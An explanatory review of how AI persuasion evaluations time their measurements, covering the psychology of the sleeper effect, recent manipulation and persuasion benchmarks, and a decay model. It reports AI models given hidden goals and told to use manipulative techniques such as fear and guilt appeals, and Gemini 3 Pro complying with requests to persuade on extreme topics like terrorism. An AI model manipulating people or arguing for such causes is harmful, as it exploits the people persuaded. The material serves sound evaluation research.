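# Delayed post-tests in evaluations of AI persuasiveness: what the sleeper effect implies for measurements taken right after exposure

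## What persuasion evaluations measure and what the sleeper effect is

A persuasion evaluation tests how far an AI system's messages or conversations move people's attitudes, beliefs or actions. Universities and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run these tests, partly because a system that reliably changes minds would be useful to political campaigns, fraudsters and propagandists. The usual evaluation asks people for their views just before a conversation with an AI and again a few minutes after it, which leaves open what their attitudes will be a month later.

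In most persuasion research, some of a message's effect wears off over time. A possible exception is the sleeper effect, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s. It occurs when a message that people at first have some reason to distrust persuades them more after a delay than it did at the start. An evaluation that stops after a few minutes would understate the influence of such a message or miss it altogether.

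### The basic experiment

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a design typical of current work. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, or to a chat with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive conversations in the first study lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the same position again.

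Suppose 400 people rate the statement "City buses should be free", and the average is 50. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk with an AI that argues for free buses, while the other half talk with it about cooking. Afterwards the bus group averages 60 and the cooking group 52. The AI's effect is the difference between the groups, 60 − 52 = 8 points. The bus group moved 10 points, but the cooking group moved 2 without hearing any argument, perhaps because answering a question twice makes people think about it, and the bus group would presumably also have moved 2 points without the argument. Random assignment justifies the subtraction because it leaves the conversation as the only systematic difference between the groups.

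The cooking group is a no-message control, meaning it receives no persuasive message and supplies the baseline. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) likewise defined the persuasive effect as the difference between the two groups' average opinions after the conversation. This calculation doesn't strictly require the rating beforehand, but including it makes the estimate more precise because researchers can allow for each person's initial opinion.

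An average effect of 8 points could mean that nearly everyone moved a little or that a minority moved a long way. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also counted conversions, and found that 48% of the people who opposed a position before talking with the AI supported it afterwards. Older studies often report only such counts, so their "percentage points" are shares of people, not positions on a rating scale.

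To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often convert the effect into d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average. If the standard deviation in the bus example is 25 points, d is 8 / 25 = 0.32. By the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, values of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80 count as small, medium and large. Because d depends on the spread as well as on the amount of persuasion, the same 8 points would give a d of 0.50 in a group whose ratings had a standard deviation of 16. Some authors use the letter for a different quantity. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) calculates d from the slope of opinion over time, so a positive value indicates a rise after exposure and a negative value indicates decay. Those figures can't be compared with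 the 0.32 above.

### The army film study

The sleeper effect came out of research for the US War Department during the Second World War. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield tested whether the army's *Why We Fight* films changed what recruits knew and believed. They published the results in 1949 as *Experiments on Mass Communication*. In one study, they tested how long the effects of the film *The Battle of Britain* lasted.

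Lowery and De Fleur describe the procedure in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*. All the men completed a questionnaire in the first week, and some companies saw the film in the second week. About a week after the showing, 900 men, half of whom had seen the film, answered a second questionnaire. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) gives this interval as five days. Nine weeks after the showing, 500 men from different companies, again half of whom had seen the film, answered the second questionnaire. No one took it twice, so the men in the nine-week group could not repeat an answer they remembered giving after the film. However, the comparison depends on the companies being alike in other respects.

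The researchers expected opinions to slip back as the men forgot the film. On a ten-item quiz, the men tested at nine weeks did retain only about half as many facts as those tested early. But while the film's effect was smaller at nine weeks on about a third of the 15 opinion items, it was larger on more than half of them. Kumkale and Albarracín report that the gap between viewers and non-viewers was wider at nine weeks than at five days, and that persuasion rose significantly among the viewers. A summary in the June 1949 bulletin of the Social Science Research Council was more guarded, describing actual increases "in some instances".

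That caution was sensible. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, objected that the finding rested on a subset of the opinion items, and that the 1949 study gave no rule for predicting which items would rise. With 15 items, a few may drift upwards by chance. The 1949 study also had no immediate post-test, meaning a measurement in the same session right after exposure. Its first measurement came days after the film, so an AI evaluator would now call both of its measurements delayed post-tests.

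### Discounting cues

Hovland and his colleagues offered one explanation for why an effect might grow: some soldiers suspected the army's motives and did not fully accept the film's message at first, then later remembered the message but not where it came from. The study could not test this, because every viewer saw the same film from the same source. The soldiers' own opinions of the film give the explanation only modest support. Lowery and De Fleur report that about 65% considered *The Battle of Britain* a true picture of events, another 33% thought it essentially true but one-sided at times, and only 2% rejected it as untrue.

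The explanation nevertheless gave later research its central concept, the discounting cue, which is information that gives people a reason to reject a message, such as an untrustworthy source or a disclaimer. An acceptance cue, such as an expert source, gives them a reason to trust it. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) varied both cues by giving Yale students identical articles and changing only the name printed at the end. An article on atomic submarines, for example, carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and that of *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, in others.

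Right after the students read the articles, a net 23.0% of cases had shifted towards the article's position when the source was trustworthy, compared with 6.6% when it was untrustworthy. Over the next four weeks, the net shift fell by 10.7 points for trustworthy sources and rose by 7.4 points for untrustworthy ones, leaving the two almost level. The students had learned and retained about the same number of facts from either kind of source, so the initial gap reflected acceptance rather than comprehension.

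### Four persistence curves

A persistence curve plots the effect of a message against the time since exposure. An immediate post-test measures only the first point on that curve. Pratkanis and colleagues distinguish four common patterns in this research. The table continues the bus example, with a second measurement after one month. The numbers are invented, and the no-message control averages 52 both times.

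| Pattern | What participants receive | Rating right after | Rating one month later | Effect against the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decay | Message only | 60 | 55 | +8, then +3 |
| Absolute sleeper effect | Message and discounting cue | 53 | 58 | +1, then +6 |
| Relative sleeper effect | Message and acceptance cue | 62 | 56 | +10, then +4 |
| | Message and discounting cue | 55 | 55 | +3, then +3 |
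| Boomerang that wears off | Message and discounting cue | 46 | 51 | −6, then −1 |

Persuasive effects most often decay over time. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* lists several possible reasons. Participants may at first give the answer they think the researcher wants, then feel no such pressure weeks later. They may also forget the information that moved them or come across arguments for the other side.

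An absolute sleeper effect is a rise in persuasion over time among people who received a discounting cue, beyond any rise in the no-message control group. Let E(t) be the cue group's average rating at time t minus the control group's. The effect requires E to be zero or more at the first measurement and larger at the second by more than chance would explain. This pattern matters most for AI evaluations because someone who saw only the first ratings would conclude that the message had barely worked.

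In a relative sleeper effect, persuasion fades less with a discounting cue than with an acceptance cue, but it never increases over time. An immediate post-test therefore does not understate the distrusted message's later effect, but it does overstate the lasting importance of the source's credibility. In the table, trust in the source appears to add 7 points on the day of exposure but only 1 point a month later.

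A boomerang occurs when a message pushes people away from the position it argues for. As the reaction fades, their ratings rise back towards where they would have been without the message, even though no one has been persuaded.

### Why the baseline matters

The boomerang group and the absolute sleeper group in the table both gain exactly 5 points over the month, so an evaluator could not tell them apart by the change alone. Comparing them with the control shows the difference. The absolute sleeper group starts level with the control or slightly above it and ends well above it, while the boomerang group starts below the control and is still below it at the end. A rating taken before the message also helps, because the boomerang group's 46 is lower than the starting average of 50, but it cannot account for anything else that happens during the month. If a fare increase had moved the control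 from 52 to 57, the absolute sleeper group's rise from 53 to 58 would not be a sleeper effect, because people who heard no argument would have moved just as far.

The boomerang problem appeared in one of Gillig and Greenwald's seven experiments. Participants heard a case for massive daily doses of vitamin C, along with a warning that the content was not necessarily factual. Their agreement rose between the first test and a second one 10 to 14 days later, but both times they agreed less than a control group that had heard a message on a different topic. The message had backfired, and this effect was fading by the second test. When Gillig and Greenwald dropped this experiment from their pooled results, the trend over time was slightly downward.

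The Yale study compared trusted with distrusted sources but had no group without a message, so the 7.4-point gain cannot be compared with ordinary drift in opinion. Hovland and Weiss acknowledged in a footnote that future research would need a neutral baseline to establish the absolute direction of the effects.

Subtracting the score of a neutral condition can make a delayed increase in persuasion look much smaller. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about fifty participants talked with both a neutral chatbot and one that tried to shift their moral judgments. On an index of movement in the intended direction, the persuasive condition scored 0.087 right after the conversation and 0.158 two weeks later, nearly double. The neutral condition also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the difference between the conditions grew only from 0.107 to 0.128,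 a small change for a sample of this size.

The same experiment shows how d can mislead. The paper reports values of 0.18 and then 0.41, but these do not follow from the means and standard deviations printed beside them. Dividing each difference by the pooled standard deviation of the two conditions gives about 0.85 and then 0.49. Dividing by the spread of the individual differences, the usual alternative for repeated measurements on the same people, gives 0.49 and then 0.31. On either calculation, d fell while the raw difference rose slightly, because responses were much more scattered at two weeks. For tracking change over time, it is safer to look first at the difference in the original units.

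### Two meanings of timing

"Timing" can refer to two features of a study. Cue timing is when people receive the discounting cue relative to the message. For example, a warning about a chatbot might appear before the conversation, next to every reply, or only after the conversation ends. Measurement timing is when researchers measure people's attitudes, which could be minutes, weeks or months after exposure.

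Across 17 experiments, Pratkanis and colleagues independently varied where the cue appeared and how long people waited before giving an opinion. They placed the cue immediately before the message, immediately after it, or a screen or two away in either direction. The first 16 experiments each took place within one laboratory session, with other messages and questions filling the delay. Only the last experiment had a longer delay, of six weeks.

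Kumkale and Albarracín pooled the available studies and found that persuasion rose more over time when the discounting cue came after the message. An AI evaluation in which every participant reads the warning before the conversation may therefore be poorly suited to detecting a sleeper effect, even if it follows participants for six months.

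## When current AI persuasion evaluations take their measurements

The best-documented recent evaluations compare people's views before and after a single conversation and report no later measurement. One is the basis of Google's tests for manipulation, and two others compare leading models from several companies. The evaluations differ in what participants rate and in what the control group does, so a delayed post-test would add different information to each.

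### Google DeepMind's protocol

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. They define manipulation as harmful persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

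Each experiment followed the same order:

1. Participants gave a first rating from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated their support for a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they stated a preference between two supplements.
2. About two-thirds of them discussed the topic with the AI for at least five back-and-forth turns. The rest turned over cards printed with arguments that favoured one side.
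3. Everyone gave the same rating again.
4. Participants made two decisions. One was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see a financial adviser. The other involved money, such as donating part of their bonus payment or staking it on their chosen investment.
5. They answered survey questions about AI and then went through a debrief, which consisted of a video, a text and a compulsory quiz.

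The AI had a hidden goal in every conversation. In half of them, the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

The second rating is an immediate post-test, and participants make the two decisions after it in the same session. The decisions show whether people will act on a new opinion straight away, but not whether they would still do so the following week. In the finance task, participants judged which investment would earn the most over five years, yet the researchers recorded that judgment only once after the conversation.

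The materials also suit a single session. The researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the non-profits that asked for donations, and they barred participants from leaving the browser window so they could not look up the non-profits. Anyone who returned a month later would have had time to search, and would already know from the debrief that the non-profits did not exist.

### What the DeepMind experiments found

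Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned toward the AI's position moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint. The table compares the AI instructed to manipulate with the printed cards. The percentages come from the participant counts, and figures in brackets are odds ratios.

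| Outcome | Public policy: AI, cards | Finance: AI, cards | Health: AI, cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 56%, 47% (1.46) | 49%, 17% (4.76) | 59%, 58% (1.04) |
| Belief flipped | 49%, 31% (2.10) | 65%, 35% (3.44) | 55%, 46% (1.42) |
| Commitment in principle | 40%, 34% (1.34) | 20%, 17% (1.20) | 21%, 20% (1.07) |
| Commitment of money | 15%, 12% (1.25) | 62%, 52% (1.52) | 11%, 10% (1.16) |

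An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in the other, so a value of 1 means no difference. It can make a difference look larger than the percentages do. In finance, strengthened beliefs were about three times as common after a conversation as after reading the cards, but the odds ratio is 4.76.

The AI's advantage was clearest in finance. In health, it significantly increased only the share of flipped beliefs, and the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did (50% against 58%). Results in India also differed from those in the UK and the US in most comparisons.

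Manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of the AI's policy messages when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not, but the two versions did not differ significantly in their effects on policy views or decisions. Counting manipulative messages is therefore a poor substitute for measuring changes in people's beliefs, whether immediately or later.

The cards make these results harder to extrapolate to later dates. They contain arguments, so their readers are not a no-message control group. If the gap between the groups widened over a month, that might be because card readers had returned to their old views while chat participants had kept their new ones, without anyone becoming more persuaded after the first day.

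Sorting beliefs into two categories poses a similar problem. A person who moves from 45 to 55 crosses the midpoint and counts as a flip, while one who moves from 10 to 45 does not. If the first person slips back to 49 a month later, the flip disappears, although 4 of the 10 points gained remain. An evaluator who wanted to track change would do better to keep the original ratings.

Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that an online experiment is far removed from real life and causes no real harm, and that they tested only text conversations between one person and one AI. They suggest future work on settings such as companionship and mental health. They do not list the lack of a later measurement as a limitation.

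### Two benchmarks of leading models

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) measured attitudes "immediately post-treatment" across two experiments with 19,145 participants. On a five-point scale, people rated their support for either raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour or letting immigrants without legal status qualify for lower in-state college fees. The researchers reduced each answer to support or no support.

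In the first experiment, in August 2025, some participants talked with one of four AI models and others watched an unrelated video. A third group in the immigration experiment watched a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement. Compared with the unrelated video, the AI conversations raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points and the advertisement raised it by 13.5. The AI argued against a minimum wage increase and moved opinion by 13.6 points. The minimum wage advertisement failed to display, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points from an earlier study, adjusting for differences between the two samples.

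In the second experiment, in November 2025, newer models argued against each participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average effect of 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 with 15.6, Gemini 3 with 14.7 and Grok 4 with 11.8.

This ranking describes the first point on each model's persistence curve. The order a month later would also depend on retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains at a delayed post-test. With hypothetical retention of 40% for Claude and 70% for Grok, the remaining effects would be about 7.5 and 8.3 points, and Grok would rank higher. The models' effects may well fade at similar rates, but an immediate post-test cannot show whether they do.

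The content of the conversations is another reason to follow up later. Chen and colleagues rated the conversations for ten persuasive strategies and found that calls to action had the strongest association with attitude change. For example, the AI might urge someone to phone a state representative that week or attend a council meeting on Tuesday. The association may not be causal, because people who were already changing their minds may have prompted more calls to action. Either way, a survey that ends with the conversation cannot show whether anyone followed the suggestions.

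In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether ordinary conversations with AI shift opinion in the same direction as deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss policies in small groups and question experts. The AI models had no instructions to persuade. The researchers assigned each of 4,088 Americans to one of six models and one of 12 topics. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the AI, and the rest chatted with it about travel. Participants rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, which averaged ten minutes in the discussion group.

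Individual ratings moved an average of 0.94 points on US political questions and 1.30 points on AI policy questions, counting moves in either direction. Across the 65 proposals, the average shifts tended to resemble those in the earlier deliberative polls. The travel group showed no such pattern. Hewitt and colleagues report no follow-up, so we don't know whether the resemblance lasted beyond the day of the conversation.

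The travel chat in *DeliberationBench* and the unrelated video in the Chen experiments are both no-message controls, so either design could reveal an absolute sleeper effect if researchers added a later measurement. According to the *DeliberationBench* supplement, the researchers told the models not to reveal their name or maker, so that opinions about AI companies would not affect people's reactions. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also removes a possible discounting cue that might produce a sleeper effect.

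| Evaluation | Outcome | Comparison group | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 0–100 rating, sorted into strengthened or flipped beliefs, plus two decisions | Cards with one-sided arguments | None: same session |
| Chen and colleagues | Five-point agreement, reduced to support or no support | Unrelated video, plus a campaign advertisement on one issue | None: immediately after exposure |
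| Hewitt and colleagues | 0–10 support for policy proposals | AI chat about travel | Rated after the chat, with no follow-up reported |

### Tests of willingness to persuade

Some evaluations measure whether an AI will try to persuade people of something harmful, rather than whether it succeeds. The research organisation FAR.AI developed one called the Attempt to Persuade Eval. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) applied it to 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence.

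The conversations are between two AI models, with no human participants. One model argues for the statement, and the other plays a person who starts out disbelieving it. A third model judges whether each of the persuader's messages is an attempt to persuade. The result is the share of those messages judged to be attempts.

Such a test cannot show persistence because it does not measure human attitudes. The software can ask the simulated person for an updated belief score after each turn, but Kowal and colleagues did not use this option in the experiments they report. Even with these scores, running the simulation again a month later would reveal little, because the simulated person would not have forgotten where an argument came from or heard the other side from friends in the meantime.

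The test is still useful for topics on which human experiments would be unethical, such as persuading someone to join a terrorist group. In a later round, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

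Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing people's beliefs or behaviour.

### What companies and the EU ask for

Google's safety report also shows how an immediate measurement can inform a decision to release a model. The company recruited 610 participants and measured their views before and after they either talked with an AI or read cards. Gemini 3 Pro outperformed the cards on most measures, but Google concluded that it had not reached the company's critical level for manipulation or any other risk, and judged it acceptable to release. The report mentions no delayed post-test. In a later post, Google DeepMind (2026) described the evaluations by Akbulut and colleagues as the foundation for how it tests its models for harmful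 manipulation.

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the critical level as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could lead to severe harm. The definition covers change over the course of interactions with the model, but does not specify when to measure the change or how long it must last. Google labels this level exploratory.

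In the same document, Google recommends a moderate level of security for models that reach the threshold, partly because it expects harm from manipulation to develop more slowly. If the harm takes time to develop, it matters whether people still hold their new beliefs after the first day, which is a reason to measure later.

Kowal and colleagues describe two of OpenAI's persuasion tests, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, in which one AI tries to get another to donate money or say a particular word. Like the Attempt to Persuade Eval, these tests have no human participants whose attitudes could be measured again later. In a third OpenAI test, based on the online forum ChangeMyView, people judge how persuasive a text is. These judgments do not measure changes in the judges' own opinions, so repeating them later would not show whether persuasion lasted.

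In April 2025, OpenAI gave manipulation a lower priority in its safety framework. Fortune (2025) quoted Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called this a mistake given the growing persuasive power of AI models. An unnamed safety researcher told the magazine that OpenAI could reasonably deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service, and that the risk is hard to evaluate before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra puts cybersecurity first because the model reached the company's critical level in that area.

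Akbulut and colleagues note that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative practices only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A definition based on outcomes does not by itself determine when evaluators should measure them, but it makes persistence relevant, because a new belief can affect a vote or an investment only if it lasts until the person acts.

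### How common immediate measurement is

These documents support the claim that prominent evaluations normally measure persuasion right after exposure, but they do not show what share of all studies measure it only then. Some studies also measure it later. The moral-judgment experiment, for example, tested people again after two weeks.

Reviews of earlier work give some indirect evidence about when evaluations take their measurements. Kowal and colleagues sort persuasion evaluations into four types. Two use human participants, whose attitudes could be measured again later. The other two rule out a delayed measurement of human attitudes because an AI model judges the persuasion or plays the person being persuaded.

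Akbulut and colleagues list the gaps in existing research as its narrow range of topics and countries, the lack of data on how often models use manipulative techniques, and the neglect of behaviour. Chen and colleagues list outdated models, too few comparisons with real campaign advertisements, and a poor understanding of the strategies AI uses. Neither list includes the scarcity of delayed post-tests. This suggests that researchers take the immediate test for granted, but the omission is weak evidence of how often they use it.

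There are also few comparable studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) included just seven, and their outcomes varied, including attitude change, policy support, compliance, and ratings of how effective a message seemed. Even a complete count of follow-ups would therefore give only a rough idea of normal practice.

### Why evaluators stop after one session

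Cost is one reason evaluations omit delayed post-tests. Kowal and colleagues describe realistic experiments with human participants as often too expensive or logistically difficult, and a delayed post-test adds further payments and reminders. It also usually needs a larger sample, because the effect has shrunk by then. Halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it with the same reliability.

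Attrition, the loss of participants between the first measurement and the follow-up, further increases the number of participants needed. If half of the effect remains after a month and 30% of participants do not return, an evaluator must recruit about 5.7 times as many people as for the immediate test (4 / 0.7). At that rate, Google's study would need about 3,500 participants instead of 610. Attrition can also bias the result if the people who return differ from those who drop out. Chen and colleagues checked for uneven dropout even though their experiments had no follow-up.

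Release schedules also discourage delayed post-tests. Google assesses a new frontier model before releasing it outside the company, and it tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development. Waiting a month for results on each version could delay the release or produce findings about a version Google had already replaced. Academic researchers have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues ran their first experiment in August 2025 and were testing newer models by early November, so a three-month follow-up of the first group would have been due just as the second experiment began.

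The schedule may lead a company to release a model before it has delayed results, but the company can still collect them later. Google's framework provides for risk assessment before and after release, and allows the company to update its conclusions as new information arrives. An evaluator could report the immediate effect in time for the release decision, contact the same participants a month later, and revise the assessment if the effect had lasted or grown.

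## How a message can gain influence after it is received, and what an immediate test then misses

A person who talks with an AI for ten minutes hears no more arguments from it afterwards, so any later growth in the conversation's effect needs another explanation. Psychologists have developed three main ones since 1949. Each assumes that the message would persuade people by itself but that a discounting cue reduces its effect at first. They differ on why the cue later has less influence.

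### Forgetting the source

Hovland and his colleagues explained the army film results by assuming that people forget the source of a message sooner than its content. Suppose a woman reads a strong case for free city buses, then learns that a bus manufacturer paid for it and dismisses it for that reason. A month later she may remember the arguments but not the sponsor, which leaves her with no reason to dismiss them.

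Hovland and Weiss could check this idea in the Yale experiment with Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, because they also asked the students to name each article's source. The most informative cases are those in which a student did not already hold the article's position and the source was untrustworthy, since these students could still be persuaded but had a reason to resist. Right after reading, they named the source in 93.4% of such cases. Four weeks later, they named it in 55.3%.

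Opinion had moved towards the untrustworthy sources even though more than half of these answers still named them. This counted against the forgetting explanation but did not rule it out. Students who had agreed with an untrustworthy source from the start remembered it better, in 76.7% of cases, so memory was poorest in the group that could show a sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss saw no clear sign that the students who changed their minds were also those who had forgotten the source, but their sample was too small to settle the question.

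Hovland and Weiss also could not show that students forgot the source faster than the content. Scores on a fact quiz about the articles with untrustworthy sources fell from 81.5% to 66.7% over the four weeks, a smaller drop than the one for source names. But the quiz was multiple choice, while students had to recall the source's name unprompted, which is harder. Hovland and Weiss considered it almost impossible to devise equivalent tests for the two.

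### Dissociation

Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed a weaker requirement. The source only has to stop coming to mind when people think about the topic. They may still remember it. For example, a student who is asked whether atomic submarines are feasible may recall the article's argument and give his opinion without thinking of *Pravda*, even if he could correctly name *Pravda* as the source.

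This became known as the dissociation hypothesis. Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues (1986), in *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?*, break it down into two assumptions, that the link between the message and the cue weakens over time and that the link between the cue and the topic weakens faster than the link between the message's content and the topic.

Hovland and Weiss also considered whether the students had come to trust the sources more, but the students' ratings of the sources' trustworthiness did not change significantly.

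Dissociation implies that a reminder of the source should cancel the sleeper effect. The Psychology Wiki, a collaborative online encyclopedia, reports that Hovland and his collaborators found this when they reminded people several weeks later who had presented the message. The result also fits simple forgetting, because a reminder would restore a source that people had forgotten. Greenwald and colleagues report that the early Yale studies showed only relative sleeper effects, so the reminder probably reopened a gap between trusted and distrusted sources rather than reversing a true rise in persuasion. In a follow-up survey, a question that begins "Last month an AI told you that..." could still bring back the distrust whose fading the survey is supposed to measure.

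The hypothesis also implies that people will never separate some sources from their messages. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect where people automatically think of the source whenever they think of the issue. A tobacco company's views on smoking might be an example.

Dissociation remained the textbook explanation for about two decades, although the evidence for it was weak. Greenwald and colleagues attribute this partly to confirmation bias. Researchers settled on one explanation early, overlooked null results, and began to accept the relative sleeper effect as sufficient evidence, so the lack of an absolute sleeper effect did not count against the hypothesis.

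Two problems eventually counted against the hypothesis that the link between message and cue weakens by itself. Kumkale and Albarracín point out that Hovland's group never explained why the cue should become harder to recall than the message when both had been equally effective at first. The hypothesis also did not predict that the order of message and cue would matter, but later experiments found a sleeper effect mainly when the cue came last.

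### Differential decay

Pratkanis and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 1988 to account for the importance of order. Differential decay means that the influence of the cue fades faster than the influence of the message. They treat the cue as a second persuasive communication that argues against the first:

1. The message pushes opinion in one direction, and the cue pushes it back by nearly the same amount. An immediate post-test finds little or no change.
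2. Both influences then fade, as persuasion normally does.
3. The cue's influence fades faster, so less and less of it remains to offset the message.
4. Opinion moves towards the message's position, until the message's own decay brings it back down.

Greenwald and colleagues explain that the rise comes from two opposed impacts that decay at different rates. The message's own impact never grows, but it fades more slowly than the impact working against it. On this account, the sleeper effect follows from the rule that persuasion wears off, even though it looks like an exception.

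Differential decay assumes that people never properly combined the message and the cue in memory, whereas dissociation assumes that they stored the two together and the link later broke. Pratkanis and colleagues also distinguish the memory of an event from its influence on opinion. A student might remember that *Pravda* wrote the article even though that fact no longer affects what he thinks about submarines. This would explain how the Yale students could name a distrusted source and still move towards its position.

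Differential decay differs less from the older dissociation hypothesis than its new name suggests. Hovland and Weiss wrote in 1951 that resistance to an untrustworthy source might fade faster than memory of the content. Pratkanis and colleagues concede that dissociation could also explain their results if placing the cue last somehow helps break its link to the message. They prefer differential decay partly because it makes the two decay rates explicit and partly because it suggests other ways to produce the effect. For example, an earlier experiment produced a similar pattern by giving people extra time to study one of two opposing messages.

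### Why the order of message and cue should matter

If a discounting cue works like a short message for the other side, research on opposing messages should help predict its effects. Pratkanis and colleagues drew on a 1959 experiment in which Miller and Campbell gave people two opposing messages in close succession. The second message had more influence when opinion was measured soon afterwards, but the first had more after a delay. Miller and Campbell concluded that opinion reflected the sum of the two messages' impacts and that the first message's impact decayed more slowly. Studies in 1964 and 1968 replicated this delayed primacy effect.

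If a persuasive message came first and a discounting cue second, the same process would produce a sleeper effect. The cue would be strongest at the time of the immediate post-test. The effect also requires that people do not merge the message and the cue into a single judgement. If the woman in the bus example immediately concludes that the whole case was advertising, she may remember that conclusion, and the message would have little influence to regain later.

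Readers are more likely to remember the cue and the message together when the cue comes first. A reader who already knows that the manufacturer sponsored the message is more likely to remember its points as the manufacturer's claims. She may also argue against each point as she reads it, so the message never makes much impression.

Kumkale and Albarracín add two reasons a sleeper effect might not occur, drawn from the elaboration-likelihood model, a theory about when people think carefully about a message and when they rely on shortcuts. A reader who has been warned may stop paying attention to the arguments, or she may find them so convincing that she disregards the warning. Either way, only one of the two influences her much, and a sleeper effect requires both. Putting the warning last does not guarantee a sleeper effect, since a reader who has already formed a firm opinion may ignore it.

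### What people remember weeks later

Data on memory have given the oldest explanation some renewed support. Pratkanis and colleagues telephoned people six weeks after they had read an article with an editor's note calling its conclusion false. Half of these readers mentioned the experiment as a recent source of information on the subject, but only 8.4% could correctly recall the note's content.

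Kumkale and Albarracín found 11 data sets that recorded how many participants remembered the discounting cue at the later test. The sleeper effect tended to be larger where fewer participants remembered the cue. They also argue that Hovland and Weiss rejected forgetting as an explanation too readily. The Yale figures for source memory combine four topics, of which at most two showed even a marginal sleeper effect, so they are weak evidence of what people remember when the effect occurs.

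Someone who cannot describe a warning may still recognise it when she sees it again. That would suggest that the memory is hard to reach rather than gone, which favours dissociation. Kumkale and Albarracín recommend testing both recall and recognition. They also doubt that researchers can ever prove that a memory has gone completely, so they regard the three explanations as very similar.

All three depend on the assumption that cues fade faster than messages, which Kumkale and Albarracín say nobody had examined directly by 2004. They suggest that which fades faster may depend on how people organise what they remember. Someone who associates the arguments mainly with bus fares will probably recall them more easily than the sponsor, while someone who associates them mainly with the manufacturer might remember the sponsor and forget the arguments. In the second case, distrust would outlast the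 message, and an immediate post-test would miss a later fall in persuasion instead of a rise.

### A model with two curves

Pratkanis and colleagues illustrate differential decay with a diagram of two fading influences and the net effect that results from them. A simple equation can express the same idea:

E(t) = M·exp(−at) − C·exp(−bt)

E(t) is again the effect against the control at time t. M and C are the initial strengths of the message and the cue, in points on the rating scale, and they fade at rates a and b respectively. The term exp(−at) starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0, halving every ln 2 / a days (about 0.693 / a), an interval called the half-life.

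At the moment of exposure, the net effect is M − C. The message is losing strength at a rate of aM points a day, and the cue is losing strength at a rate of bC. The net effect therefore rises at first only if bC is greater than aM. When b is also greater than a, the rise continues until the two losses are equal, which happens at:

t* = ln(bC / aM) / (b − a)

After that point, the message's decay dominates and the effect falls.

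If the message and the cue fade at the same rate, the net effect can only shrink towards zero, so forgetting alone can't produce a sleeper effect. If the cue fades more slowly than the message, the net effect can rise at first only if C is greater than M, and that rise is a boomerang effect wearing off. An absolute sleeper effect requires the cue to fade faster than the message and C to lie between aM / b and M. The cue is then strong enough to suppress the message's effect but too weak to push opinion the other way.

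The model makes the strong assumptions that each influence loses a constant proportion of its strength every day and that the message and cue act separately, so that one can be subtracted from the other. The second assumption is doubtful when the cue comes first. Greenwald and colleagues say that their analysis of separate impacts does not apply then, because the cue changes how people interpret the message from the outset.

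### A worked example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an AI's argument for free buses would raise support by 10 points, and a warning afterwards takes away 9 of them. The argument's influence has a half-life of 60 days and the warning's has a half-life of 10 days, so the daily decay rates are about 0.0116 for the argument (a) and 0.0693 for the warning (b).

The immediate effect is 10 − 9 = 1.0 point. After a week, the argument retains 9.2 points and the warning 5.5, for a net effect of 3.7. The formula gives a peak at ln(5.4) / 0.0578, or about 29 days. By then the argument is down to 7.2 points and the warning to 1.2, for a net effect of about 5.9. After 180 days the warning has almost no influence, and the argument retains only 1.25 points.

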